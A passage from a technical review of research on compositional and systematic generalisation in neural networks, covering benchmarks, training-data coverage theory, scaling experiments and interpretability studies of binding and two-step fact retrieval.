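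|---|---|---|---|
| Finding passages in a long text (MRCRv2) | Up to 64 times | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| Following links in a graph (GraphWalks) | 2 to 8 times | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
| Mixed questions on documents (LongBench Pro) | 8 times | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| Comparing categories (OOLONG) | 8 times | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| Listing pairs of users (OOLONG-Pairs) | 4 times | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
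| Choosing the best answer (Ada-LEval) | 16 times | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The comparison in the first row is unfair because its test texts have two to four million tokens (words or pieces of words), while the plain model was built for about 262,000. The OOLONG-Pairs result is more informative because its texts fit easily into the plain model's prompt.

On GraphWalks, the generalisation comes mostly from the program rather than the network. A version of the harness that could write programs but not call the model on pieces of text also rose from 0.14 to 0.84. A loop in Python works for a list of any length, which is the advantage that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed for classical systems. On OOLONG, the program can repeat the labelling step, but the network has to label each question because that requires understanding it. Without those calls to the model, the score fell from 0.14 to zero.

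The network also has to write a suitable program, which is what training improved. But a familiar strategy is not always suitable. With Pi, a more conventional harness for coding agents, the model solved a short OOLONG task, then took almost the same steps on a longer one and got the answer wrong. Some strategies it had learned with Pi, such as reading a fixed portion of the data, work only on short texts.

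Zhang and colleagues express these two requirements as a bound. If the highest possible score is 1, then

score on new tasks ≥ 1 − e − h − l,

where e is the shortfall on the training tasks, h measures how much the root's choice of program changes on the new tasks, and l measures how much worse the same programs perform there. With values of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.08, the score would be at least 0.77. The bound separates the ways in which an agent can fail, but it gives no reason to expect h and l to be small.

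The same kind of training raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5 per cent on eight harder benchmarks that did not share the structure of the training tasks. To improve on this, Zhang's team had Claude Opus 5.5 examine separate samples of each benchmark, propose a program that would solve it, and invent artificial tasks that the same program would also solve. After training on worked solutions to these tasks, the model averaged 58.5 per cent. This is useful engineering, but it resembles giving a module network the right layout in advance, because the training tasks were made to fit the tests.

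A last experiment by Zhang and colleagues tests recombination more directly. They took 87 tasks that the newly trained model solved 97.5 per cent of the time and joined them into chains of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks did not affect one another, the model should have completed about 0.975⁴, or 90 per cent, of the chains. It completed 55.2 per cent, even with two attempts at each task. Advising it to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the harness lowered the completion rate to 47.2 per cent, but training it to do so raised the rate to 77.5 per cent. The 90 per cent estimate is probably a little high, because the team had picked tasks that the model was good at. Even so, the shortfall resembles the gap that Press and colleagues found between knowing two facts and combining them, with whole tasks in place of facts.

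### Consistency in late 2026

The failures from 2022 and 2023 are a poor guide to what models can do now. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It also mentions that the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers, has been formalised in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A long proof combines many familiar steps in a new order, so models that can produce one are far beyond GPT-3's failures on two-step problems.

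A model that solves hard problems may still fail on some variants of an easy one. SAGE-Eval, a 2025 benchmark by Chen Yueh-Han, Guy Davidson and Brenden Lake, tests for this with well-established safety facts. If a parent packing melon balls for a ten-month-old asks what else to include, a good answer warns that melon balls are a choking hazard. The benchmark has 104 such facts and about 100 questions for each. A model passes a fact only if it gives the warning in response to every question. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025, passed 58 per cent of the facts.

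Kelly and colleagues applied a similar standard to 18 models, nearly all released in the second half of 2026. Their exam has 136 families of four easy questions, on tasks such as counting objects in a picture or following simple rules. The questions in a family differ only in details such as names or layout. Each model tried every question six times. The strictest score for a family is the probability that all 16 answers are correct when four of the six tries at each question are picked at random. A single wrong answer in the 24 tries lowers this score from 1 to 1/3.

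| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on all sixteen tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Many of the errors look like the gaps that Fodor and Pylyshyn said minds do not have. In most of the families where one of the twelve best models made any mistake, it got three of the four questions right on every try and failed only on the other. Failing one question also only weakly predicts failing the others. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures were spread independently over the questions, it would score 77.4 per cent on the strict measure, close to its actual 80.5.

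But most of these gaps are probably not failures to recombine. Kelly and colleagues trace 73 per cent of the wrong answers to misperceiving a picture, for example by miscounting overlapping objects. Different models also tend to fail on the same question. In one family, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which suggests that something about that picture was harder to make out. Another 8 per cent of the errors fit the old complaint about lookup tables better, because the model gave the standard answer to a well-known riddle whose key detail had changed, or accepted a false assumption in the question.

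The best models are close to perfect on rule-following and arithmetic. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 per cent on the strict measure in that category, and Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5. Much of this performance still depends on written reasoning. When Kelly's team had Gemini 4 Carbon reason less before answering, its score in that category fell to 55.1 per cent, while its score on pictures fell only from 69.9 to 66.8.

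The exam is less informative about how models compare with people. The researchers selected questions that at least one model had failed, then discarded those that too many people got wrong. Even so, individual people answered only 90.8 per cent of the remaining original questions correctly, a lower score than several of the models achieved. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question several times, so their consistency is unknown.

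Failed attempts also matter less in a search for a proof than in an exam of this kind. Someone searching for a proof can discard any number of them, because a proof checker will reject a wrong step, whereas Kelly and colleagues count every one. All 18 models got at least one answer right in nearly every family, so even the weakest would score close to perfect if one success per family were enough, as it is when searching for a proof.

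## What the training examples must cover, 2023 to 2026

In earlier work, some of the largest changes in results came from changing the training examples rather than the network. In SQOOP, giving each character a second partner in training made one unreliable network almost perfect in most runs. Standard networks solved SCAN's "jump" split once the training set contained enough other verbs. Since 2023, several groups have therefore studied the conditions under which networks generalise systematically, rather than whether they can. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2025), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, note that representations with separate parts help with new combinations, but that it was unclear when such representations are enough.

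### Every part, and no separate groups

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, studied pictures of two simple shapes, one of which can partly cover the other. A computer makes such a picture by drawing each shape separately and then combining the drawings:

f(a, b) = C(φ₁(a), φ₂(b)),

where a and b list the position, size, colour and so on of the two shapes, φ₁ and φ₂ draw them, and C combines the drawings.

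A training set has compositional support if every setting of each shape that occurs in the test also occurs somewhere in training. It can meet this condition with few combinations. In the main example, one shape always keeps its basic form, b₀ or a₀, while the other varies freely. If C simply adds the drawings together, these pictures determine all the others, because

f(a, b) = f(a, b₀) + f(a₀, b) − f(a₀, b₀),

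and training includes all three pictures on the right. If one shape can hide another, training must also show every part of the hidden shape at least once. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that, under these and some technical conditions, a model that fits the training set perfectly also draws every new pair correctly, provided that it has the right C built in.

They compared a two-step network of this kind with an undivided one. A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 is no better than always drawing the average picture.

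| Training pictures | Network | Score on all combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | Undivided | 0.93 |
| One shape nearly fixed | Undivided | −0.50 |
| One shape nearly fixed | Two-step | 0.95 |
| One shape nearly fixed, some positions missing | Two-step | 0.90 |
| Shapes always very similar | Two-step | 0.59 |

The undivided network drew familiar combinations well in both cases, so it had learned its training set. The same pictures were enough for one network but not the other, so good coverage does not replace a suitable design. Having C built in is also a large advantage, like giving a module network the right layout. When some positions were missing, the errors occurred at exactly those positions. The conditions are sufficient but not all necessary, since one two-step network broke the condition about hidden parts and still scored 0.98.

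Compositional support is not always enough, even for a network with the right structure. In *Discovering Modular Solutions that Generalize Compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) used tasks that each mix a few modules, where a module is a set of network weights. The grid shows their example, with six modules lettered A to F and two in each task.

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
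| **A** | Training | | | | Test |
| **B** | | Training | | | |
| **C** | | | Missing link | | |
| **D** | | | | Training | |
| **E** | | | | | Training |

Every module appears in training, so the grid has compositional support. But A, B and C appear only with one another, and so do D, E and F. Training has connected support if no group of modules is separated from the rest in this way. Adding tasks that combine C and D would connect the two groups.

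A tiny network shows why the link matters. It has one input x and two hidden units, each of which passes on its signal if it is positive and otherwise gives 0. The output is the sum of the two units. Module A gives the hidden units the weights (1, 0), and module F gives them (−1, 0). Mixed equally, these cancel to (0, 0), so the output is always 0. In a second network, D, E and F have their two weights in the opposite order, so F is (0, −1). A and F together then give (1, −1), and the output is the absolute value of x. The two networks give the same outputs on every training task, because swapping both hidden units does not change their sum. Their outputs differ on the test, and a learner could not work out which network is right from any amount of data from the training tasks.

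Schug and colleagues proved that compositional and connected support are enough if the learner has the same design and size as the network that generated the tasks and fits the training tasks perfectly. The number of tasks it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules. With two modules per task, three random mixtures of each linked pair are enough, so the five linked pairs in the grid need 15 tasks. The learner needs unlimited examples of each training task, and it also gets examples of a new task to work out the mixture. It must not be too large, because a learner with more modules than training tasks could use one module for each task and learn nothing about what the tasks share.

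A training set of blue rectangles and green triangles has the same defect as the grid. Adding blue circles and red triangles doesn't fix it, because all the rectangles and circles are still blue and all the triangles are green or red. A few green rectangles would connect the two groups.

### More tasks and larger networks

The proof by Schug and colleagues applies to a learner that already has the right structure. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) asked whether an ordinary network could generalise compositionally without that structure.

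They start with a definition. A compositional task family has M modules, of which each task uses at most K. A list z of M numbers between 0 and 1 specifies how much of each module a task uses, and a composition operator C turns z into the task itself, which is a function from inputs to outputs. The operator must meet two conditions:

1. Different lists give different tasks.
2. The length of the shortest program for C grows more slowly than exponentially as K increases.

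The condition on program length excludes families in which every combination has its own unrelated meaning, as idioms do, because the program would have to list every meaning.

A network generalises over the family if there is a training set, whose number of tasks also grows more slowly than exponentially in K, such that

weights θ minimise the average error on the training tasks ⇒ θ minimise the average error on all tasks.

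Taken literally, this is extremely strict, because a network large enough to memorise its training tasks can fit them perfectly with many different settings of its weights, and some of those settings give wrong answers on other tasks. The experiments test only whether the settings that training finds also work on other tasks, which is a weaker condition.

Most of the experiments use a family called the hyperteacher, in which each task is itself a small network:

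output = Ω ReLU((z₁Θ₁ + z₂Θ₂ + … + z_MΘ_M) x).

Each module Θ is a table of random weights, and Ω is a table of weights that all tasks share. ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The learner is a plain fully connected network that receives x and a description of the task, and nothing in its design keeps the modules separate.

Redhardt and colleagues held out between 12.5 and 99.9 per cent of the tasks. As the task families grew, the learner needed more training tasks, but this number rose more slowly than the total number of tasks. Larger networks generalised better, given enough data, even though they can also memorise more. Transformers needed fewer training tasks than plain networks, and the same pattern appeared in a grid world where an agent had to satisfy combinations of preferences.

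The form of the task description made little difference. With 16 modules and up to three per task, the learner scored 1.00 on held-out tasks when given z directly or a sentence naming the modules, and 0.95 to 0.98 when given a scrambled version of z or only some examples of the task.

Coverage did matter. Scores dropped when one module never appeared in training or when the modules formed two separate groups. Making a few modules much more common than the rest did not lower scores, but making a few very rare did. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a network can memorise the handful of tasks in which a rare module appears.

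They also proved that a plain network can imitate any hyperteacher to within an error of ε with a number of neurons that grows no faster than

1/√ε + M.

The proof builds such a network. Mixing the modules is easy, since each unit already computes a weighted sum. The network must then multiply the mixed weights by the input, which ordinary units cannot do directly. However,

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4,

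and a network can approximate a square with a series of straight lines. Ten lines between 0 and 1 keep the error below 0.003, and a hundred keep it below 0.00003. Because the multiplications come after the mixing, their number does not depend on M. With six modules per task, going from 16 to 32 modules raises the number of combinations from 8,008 to 906,192, while the part of the network that depends on M only doubles.

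The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Liška's recurrent networks, for example, rarely found the general solution that their design allowed. Redhardt and colleagues point to evidence that training favours simple solutions, and memorising becomes less simple as a family grows. That would explain their results, but they leave open the conditions under which it must happen. The theorem also does not specify how many training tasks are needed. Outside artificial data, nobody knows the modules well enough to check whether the training set covers them.

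### Variety and quantity

Scaling up can also mean collecting more examples of the same combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, separated this from adding new combinations. They trained networks to name two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. Each property had n values, and each value appeared in training with only k values of the other property, so the networks saw nk of the n² combinations.

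When each property had three values and each value was paired in training with two values of the other property, the networks named both properties almost perfectly in familiar combinations. In new combinations, their accuracy on digits fell by about 78 per cent, though accuracy on some other properties, such as orientation, hardly fell. With four times as many pictures, accuracy was still 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

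The experiment on quantity is limited because it used only one partner for each value. Every digit had its own colour, so a network could name the digit from its colour alone, and more pictures of the same combinations could not have corrected this. The experiment therefore does not rule out that more pictures help when each value has several partners.

The evidence that variety in the training examples helps is stronger. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy on new combinations rose when they added values, and also when they kept the same values but showed each one in more combinations.

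| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|
| Under 10% | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Above 90% on most datasets |

Needing three quarters of the combinations is a poor return on training, and even these figures are optimistic, because the team used the test pictures to choose the best version of each network. They proved that far fewer could be enough if the network's internal code for a picture were the sum of one code for each property. In that case,

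blue triangle = blue rectangle + green triangle − green rectangle,

and two partners per value suffice. For ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 combinations out of 100. Networks trained from scratch came close to such codes only after seeing most of the combinations, when they had little left to gain. Large pretrained networks had them in part. With two partners per value, the best of these got more than 90 per cent right on some properties but was far from perfect on others.

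Collecting more pictures from the web may not supply the missing variety. Uselis and colleagues found that most pairs of nouns and adjectives never occurred together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. Phrases like "melted apple" were rare or absent.

How evenly the combinations occur matters as well. Wold and colleagues tested this with a version of SCAN that has eight verbs and in which every command joins two instructions. In training, one verb, for instance "jump", appeared only in the instruction to be carried out second, as in "walk and jump" or "jump after walk". In the test, the network had to carry it out first. The researchers varied which verbs filled the second instruction in training and measured their variety by the entropy

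H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v),

where p(v) is the share of verb v. If the verb is always "jump", H is 0. If all eight verbs are equally common, it is 3.

At an entropy of 0, the second instruction always contains "jump", so a network has little chance to learn to separate the effect of the instruction's position from the effect of the verb. All the standard networks did badly when entropy was low and almost perfectly when it was high. Increasing the number of distinct training commands from 3,000 to 6,000 made little difference to the Transformer, and larger networks did no better. A network built to treat verbs as interchangeable, like the one by Gordon's team, succeeded at every entropy level.

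Training sets with the same entropy can still differ in difficulty, however. An entropy of 2 can mean that four verbs are equally common and the other four are missing, or that all eight occur but "jump" makes up about 63 per cent. The Transformer scored about 80 per cent in the first case and close to 100 per cent in the second. It did better with a few examples of every verb than with many examples of only some. This fits what Redhardt and colleagues found about common modules.

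### New in form, new in function

In all of these studies, a combination counts as new if it did not occur in training. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, showed that this criterion can be misleading. They studied sequences of functions that edit strings. "Filter" keeps only the vowels, "mode" returns the most frequent letter, and "sort" puts letters in alphabetical order. The table shows three sequences applied to two words.

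| Sequence | "banana" | "pepper" |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, mode, sort | aaa → a → a | ee → e → e |
| Sort, filter, mode | aaabnn → aaa → a | eepppr → ee → e |
| Mode, sort, filter | a → a → a | p → p → nothing |

The top two sequences give the same answer for every word. The third agrees with them whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel. Pruthi and colleagues call two sequences composition equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. A network trained on "filter, mode, sort" can therefore answer "sort, filter, mode" correctly by reusing a function it has already learned, even though it never saw that order in training. Compound divergence, which compares how often groups of rules occur together, would not distinguish this test sequence from one that requires a new function.

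They trained small Transformers on two sets of functions. One set contained six string functions, including the three above, and the other contained six random tables that replace each letter with another. A new sequence of these tables almost always does something that no other sequence does. The direct models trained only on final answers, while the step-by-step models also trained on the result of each function.

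On the random tables, the direct models got none of the new sequences right. With two tables per sequence, the models had trained on 24 of the 30 possible pairs. They could apply those 24 to new strings but failed completely on the other six. Pruthi and colleagues also added a function that does nothing, so moving it changes a sequence's form but not what the sequence does. With this function added, the direct models became nearly perfect on new sequences of the same length.

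With the six string functions, the researchers could vary how many test sequences had an equivalent in training.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy of direct models |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

The table suggests that equivalents are necessary but not sufficient. If the network could use all of them, it should score about 39 per cent, not 10, on a test in which half the sequences had one. Pruthi and colleagues found that a direct model needed to see about four or five versions of a function before it recognised another.

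The near-zero score also depends on a very broad definition of equivalence. For this experiment, the researchers linked two sequences if they gave the same output for at least 1 per cent of strings, and treated all sequences connected by such links as one class. Accuracy with no shared classes was 28 per cent when they required agreement on half of the strings, and 84 per cent when they required agreement on 95 per cent. They attribute these higher scores to weaker equivalences that the stricter rule leaves undetected. That is plausible, but it means the direct models failed only when a test sequence had almost nothing in common with any training sequence. Leaving out a whole class can also remove familiar endings from training, because sequences in the same class often end with the same functions. The random tables are better evidence because they avoid both problems.

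Two differences may explain why the networks of Redhardt and colleagues, unlike these, generalised well without seeing any intermediate results. First, a hyperteacher adds its modules together, whereas each table here works on the output of the one before. Second, there were only six tables here, so a network can memorise 24 pairs of tables, each with 26 letters, as 624 separate entries without learning to apply one table after another. Redhardt and colleagues expect memorising to become less likely only as a family of tasks becomes large. Pruthi's team also tried a Transformer with 12 layers instead of 3, and the results were similar.

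### Coverage and step-by-step models

The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on new sequences of familiar length, including sequences of random tables. At each step, they only had to apply one known function to a string already written out.

Their weakness was module coverage, the extent to which training shows each function in the positions and next to the neighbours it will have in the test. Pruthi and colleagues measured differences in position with

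D = (1/k) Σⱼ Σᵢ qᵢⱼ ln(qᵢⱼ / pᵢⱼ),

where k is the length of the sequences, and pᵢⱼ and qᵢⱼ are the shares of training and test sequences with function i in position j. If "sort" comes first in 90 per cent of training sequences and "filter" in the other 10, and the test reverses these shares, the first position contributes 0.9 ln 9 − 0.1 ln 9 ≈ 1.76 to the sum. If a function never occupies a position in training but does in the test, D is infinite. That is the case Hadley called strong systematicity, so D turns his levels into a scale.

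Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, for both direct and step-by-step models. Among the step-by-step models, those with relative positions did better than those with absolute ones. Step-by-step models did well on sequences close in length to those in training, but were much less reliable on others. On the string functions, they sometimes wrote wrong intermediate results but the right final answer, evidently because equivalent sequences gave them a shortcut. This never happened with the random tables.

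The team also fine-tuned Llama 3-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, to predict the output of short programs from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. They had six different solutions to each of nine programming problems. When training included four of the six solutions to a problem, accuracy on the other two rose substantially. It barely rose when training included only solutions to other problems. Replacing the functions' names with random strings did not change this. The result suggests that equivalence between programs matters, but solutions to the same problem often resemble each other in other ways too, and Pruthi and colleagues do not claim that equivalence is the only cause.

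### Which earlier successes are in doubt?

Pruthi and colleagues argue that many reported successes of direct models may be artefacts of test design. Their one specific example is a 2024 study by Ramesh and colleagues, in which direct models partly generalised to new sequences of random tables. Pruthi and colleagues attribute that result to a do-nothing function used for padding, and to an average that probably included trained sequences.

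The same criticism seems to apply to the string-editing language PCFG SET. One of its held-out pairs was "repeat remove_second". Since "remove_second" discards the second of two strings, the pair does the same as "repeat" alone. A Transformer did far better on instructions with this pair than on those with "swap repeat", which has no simple equivalent. Such equivalence probably also explains part of the later score of 96 per cent on new pairs, but the score is too high for it to explain all of it unless the other pairs had equivalents too.

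Other successes are less likely to depend on test tasks being equivalent to training tasks. Redhardt and colleagues require different lists of modules to give different tasks, which rules out exact equivalents but not close resemblance. The idea of equivalent tasks does not carry over directly to SCAN, where a command has no separate input string. A looser version, that a model should handle a new command if it has seen another that produces the same actions, predicts the wrong result there. The LSTM saw "run right twice and run right twice" in training, which produces the same actions as "run around right", but it still got almost every "around right" command wrong.

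The criticism applies more to language models tested on immediate answers than to those that write out their reasoning. The latter are closer to the step-by-step models, for which equivalence was not the main source of success. Success on an equivalent sequence still has some value, because to treat "sort, filter, mode" like "filter, mode, sort", a network has to recognise that the order makes no difference there. But Fodor and Pylyshyn's example requires more. "Mary loves John" has the same words as "John loves Mary" but a different meaning, so it is new in function as well as in form.

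## Evidence from inside trained networks, 2021 to 2026

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about internal states, which a benchmark like SCAN does not measure. Vegner and colleagues describe three situations that can arise, depending on whether the test is sound, meaning that a network cannot pass it without generalising systematically.

| Test | Behaviour | What may lie behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed | Systematic | Systematic representations, or a shortcut |
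| Sound | Systematic | Systematic representations, if Fodor and Pylyshyn were right |
| Sound | Unsystematic | No systematic representations, or a failure to use them |

Psychologists who study animals have also run into flawed tests. To find out whether an animal understands "same" and "different", they show it a pair of shapes and let it choose which of two other pairs matches the first. Some animals succeeded just by responding to how varied the shapes were.

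If a network passes a sound test of systematic generalisation, Fodor and Pylyshyn would infer that it has systematic representations, but only examining the inside of the network can confirm this. If a network passed without such representations, that would be a major result, because it would meet their challenge.

Failing a sound test doesn't prove that a model lacks compositional representations, either. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, imagine a program that represents colour and shape separately but assigns a very low probability to blue objects. It might label a blue circle "red circle" even though its representations are perfectly compositional.

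Researchers have three main ways of studying the inside of a trained network. Probing trains a simple classifier to read a property, such as an object's colour, from the activity of a network's units. Ablation removes some connections or a pattern of activity and measures which abilities get worse. Intervention replaces some of the activity, often with activity from a different input, and checks whether the output changes as predicted.

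Only ablation and intervention test whether a network uses what researchers have found in it. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which probes could read properties that were only noise in the data. In a 2024 study, a probe could read the hidden variables of a task from a Transformer's activity, but the Transformer still failed on new combinations of them. It succeeded only when the researchers added a second network that took those variables as an explicit input.

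### What probes can read

Redhardt and colleagues found that ordinary networks generalised to new combinations of modules once they had enough varied training tasks. To probe those networks, they trained a linear decoder, which can only take weighted sums of the units' activity, to recover how much of each module a task used.

The strongest evidence came from networks that received a few worked examples of each task instead of a description. Linear decoders were used to identify the modules that made up each task. One that read the examples directly scored −0.23, worse than always guessing the average, while one that read the network's third layer scored 0.90 out of a possible 1. The network had evidently inferred the modules from the examples. Across networks of different sizes, the decoder's score correlated closely with the score on new tasks. Even when the input listed the modules explicitly,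 networks that generalised badly had lost part of this information by their deeper layers.

Redhardt and colleagues also proved that if a network gets nearly all tasks right, and different tasks have sufficiently different answers, some decoder must be able to recover the parts. This is not very surprising, since the network's answers are enough to identify the task. The theorem does not guarantee that the decoder is linear, but experiments found that a linear one is enough.

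Redhardt's team then tested four image generators on 27 kinds of prompt, such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". A separate model judged whether each picture was correct. Each generator did better on the kinds of prompt whose parts a decoder could read from the generator's internal activity. Depending on the generator, this relationship accounted for 49 to 76 per cent of the variation in success. But they did not alter the activity to see whether the pictures changed, and an unusual prompt might make the parts harder both to decode and to draw.

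Readable parts and correct behaviour do not always go together. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, tested twelve language models with 2 to 14 billion weights on what follows from a phrase:

- A runner who set a new record set a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief.
- A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
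- A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not.

Performance varied greatly between versions of the same model. On the first task, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100, while the version trained further to follow instructions scored 18. Yet the internal measures were consistently above chance and differed little between versions. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models reliably form compositional representations but do not reliably turn them into correct answers.

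The low scores may simply reflect some models' trouble with the format of the question. On the elephant task, five of the twelve models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if both answers were equally common. The probes for the first two tasks also benefited from training on labelled examples. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show that the models use the information.

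### Removing a part

Earlier researchers had probed Transformers trained on sequences of matching brackets and found what looked like a stack, a record of which brackets are still open. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) used ablation to test whether the network relies on this record. When Singh removed the direction in the network's activity that carried it, accuracy on whole sequences fell almost to zero, which is evidence that the network uses the record.

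Lepori and colleagues used ablation to test whether networks divide a task into parts. Their networks had to pick the odd one out of four pictures, each containing two shapes. In the other three pictures, one shape was inside the other and touching it. A network could learn "inside" and "touching" separately, or learn only what such pictures look like as a whole.

After training a network, they froze its weights and searched for a small set of connections that could detect "inside" on its own. If the network had learned the two conditions separately, this subnetwork should do better when the odd picture broke the "inside" condition than when it broke the "touching" condition. With the subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should show the opposite pattern.

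The results mostly followed this pattern, both for pictures and for grammatical agreement in sentences. For the language tasks, pretraining made the division more reliable. But when the task combined "touching" with the number of shapes, the network had a compact subnetwork for touching but no comparable one for number. A search through so many connections can also create a subnetwork instead of finding one. Lepori's team therefore repeated the search on networks with random weights, and for three of the subtasks the results did not differ significantly from those for the trained networks.

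A network can have separate parts without reusing them. Lepori and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Róbert Csordás and others that found separate subnetworks for addition and multiplication in a network trained on both. But on SCAN, the subnetwork that handled one portion of the commands often failed on another. Lepori's team objects that the earlier study never looked for a general "repeat" operation. Their own study did not test new combinations, and they leave open how separate subnetworks relate to compositional generalisation.

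### How language models keep track of who has what

After reading that Alice's home is the capital of France and Bob's is the capital of Thailand, a language model can say which city Bob lives in. To do so, it must bind each person to the right country. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that models do this with tags, which they call binding IDs. The activity at a word is roughly the sum of two vectors:

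activity at "France" ≈ vector for France + tag for the first pair.

"Alice" carries the same tag as her country, so the model can answer a question about Alice by finding the country with that tag. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the two name-country pairs by averaging over many texts, then used that difference to swap the tags in a Llama model with 30 billion weights.

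| Tags exchanged | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' tags | 0% | 3% |
| The people's tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Swapping either set of tags broke the correct pairing, and swapping both restored it. When the researchers used random vectors instead, accuracy stayed at 97 per cent or higher. These results are strong evidence that the model uses the tags.

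The method resembles Smolensky's fillers and roles, except that the model adds the vectors instead of multiplying them. Addition would fail if the model stored the whole text in one vector, because swapping France and Thailand would not change the sum. Addition works here because a Transformer keeps separate activity for each word.

Vegner and colleagues point out that this experiment does not test systematicity. "Alice lives in France" has no sensible counterpart in which France lives in Alice, so the experiment cannot show whether a model that represents aRb can also represent bRa.

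Tagging also becomes less reliable in longer texts. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three ways in which a model might find an answer. Take these two texts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the activity at the last word of the second text into the model while it processed the first text. The model's new answer depends on what that activity contains.

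| Content of the copied activity | Answer to the first text |
|---|---|
| The position of the right pair (second) | Jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | Ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | Pie |

In lists of 20 groups, position alone determined the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated by also using the name and the pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights, and an account combining all three mechanisms agreed 95 per cent with the models' predictions. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also found that the positional account worked well at the edges of a list but much less well in the middle.

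Binding is harder when a text describes things that change. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that the models it studied tended to gather the relevant statements when a question required them, and did not keep a running record of what was in each box.

### Circuits for two-step facts

Binding connects things within a text, but a model may also have to combine facts stored in its weights. For example, it may have to say when the author of *Emma* was born without writing down any steps. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) examines how a Transformer learns to do this.

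They invented 40,000 simple facts about 2,000 entities and trained a network on all of them. The training set also included about 270,000 two-step facts, none of which drew on a reserved 5 per cent of the simple facts. After about 14,000 training steps, the network fitted its training set but got at most 9 per cent of new two-step questions about the other facts right. After roughly 50 times as much training, it answered almost all of them correctly. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. The network got no two-step questions about the reserved facts right, even after two million training steps.

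Wang and colleagues traced the computation by replacing activity at different points in the network. The lower layers looked up the first fact to find the linking entity, such as Jane Austen, and the upper layers used that entity to look up the second fact. Early in training, the network had mostly memorised each two-step fact as a single unit.

Memorising everything takes about 310,000 entries, while the two-stage circuit needs at most 80,000, enough for two copies of the simple facts. Training included weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights and so favours solutions that store less. Stronger weight decay sped up the change, as we would expect if this explanation is right.

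The circuit also explains the failures. The upper layers need their own copy of any fact used in the second step, and nothing in training led the network to store the reserved facts there. When the task was to compare two entities, such as by age, the network looked up both facts in parallel in the lower layers, and it then generalised to the reserved facts too.

If the trouble comes from storing facts twice, using the same weights in every layer should help. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, trained such a network, and it learned to answer two-step questions about reserved facts. They then taught it 2,000 new facts. The network could often combine a new fact with an old one immediately if the new fact came first. When the new fact came second, it found the linking entity but not the answer, so shared weights had not given it a rule that applied to every fact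 it knew.

He and colleagues also produced what they call "fake" grokking. They added training questions that used each reserved fact in the second step but not the first. The network's accuracy rose late in training as usual, but the linking entity did not appear in its middle layers. This network could memorise new facts but did not learn to combine them with old ones, a weakness its test scores had not revealed. However, the evidence about its middle layers comes from reading their activity, so the linking entity might have been present in a form that the method missed.

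### Are these networks merely implementing symbols?

If a network binds names to values and chains facts together, Fodor and Pylyshyn can still say that it merely implements a classical system. Woydt and colleagues explain that, on Fodor and Pylyshyn's view, the network's internal states would then be "irrelevant for psychological theory".

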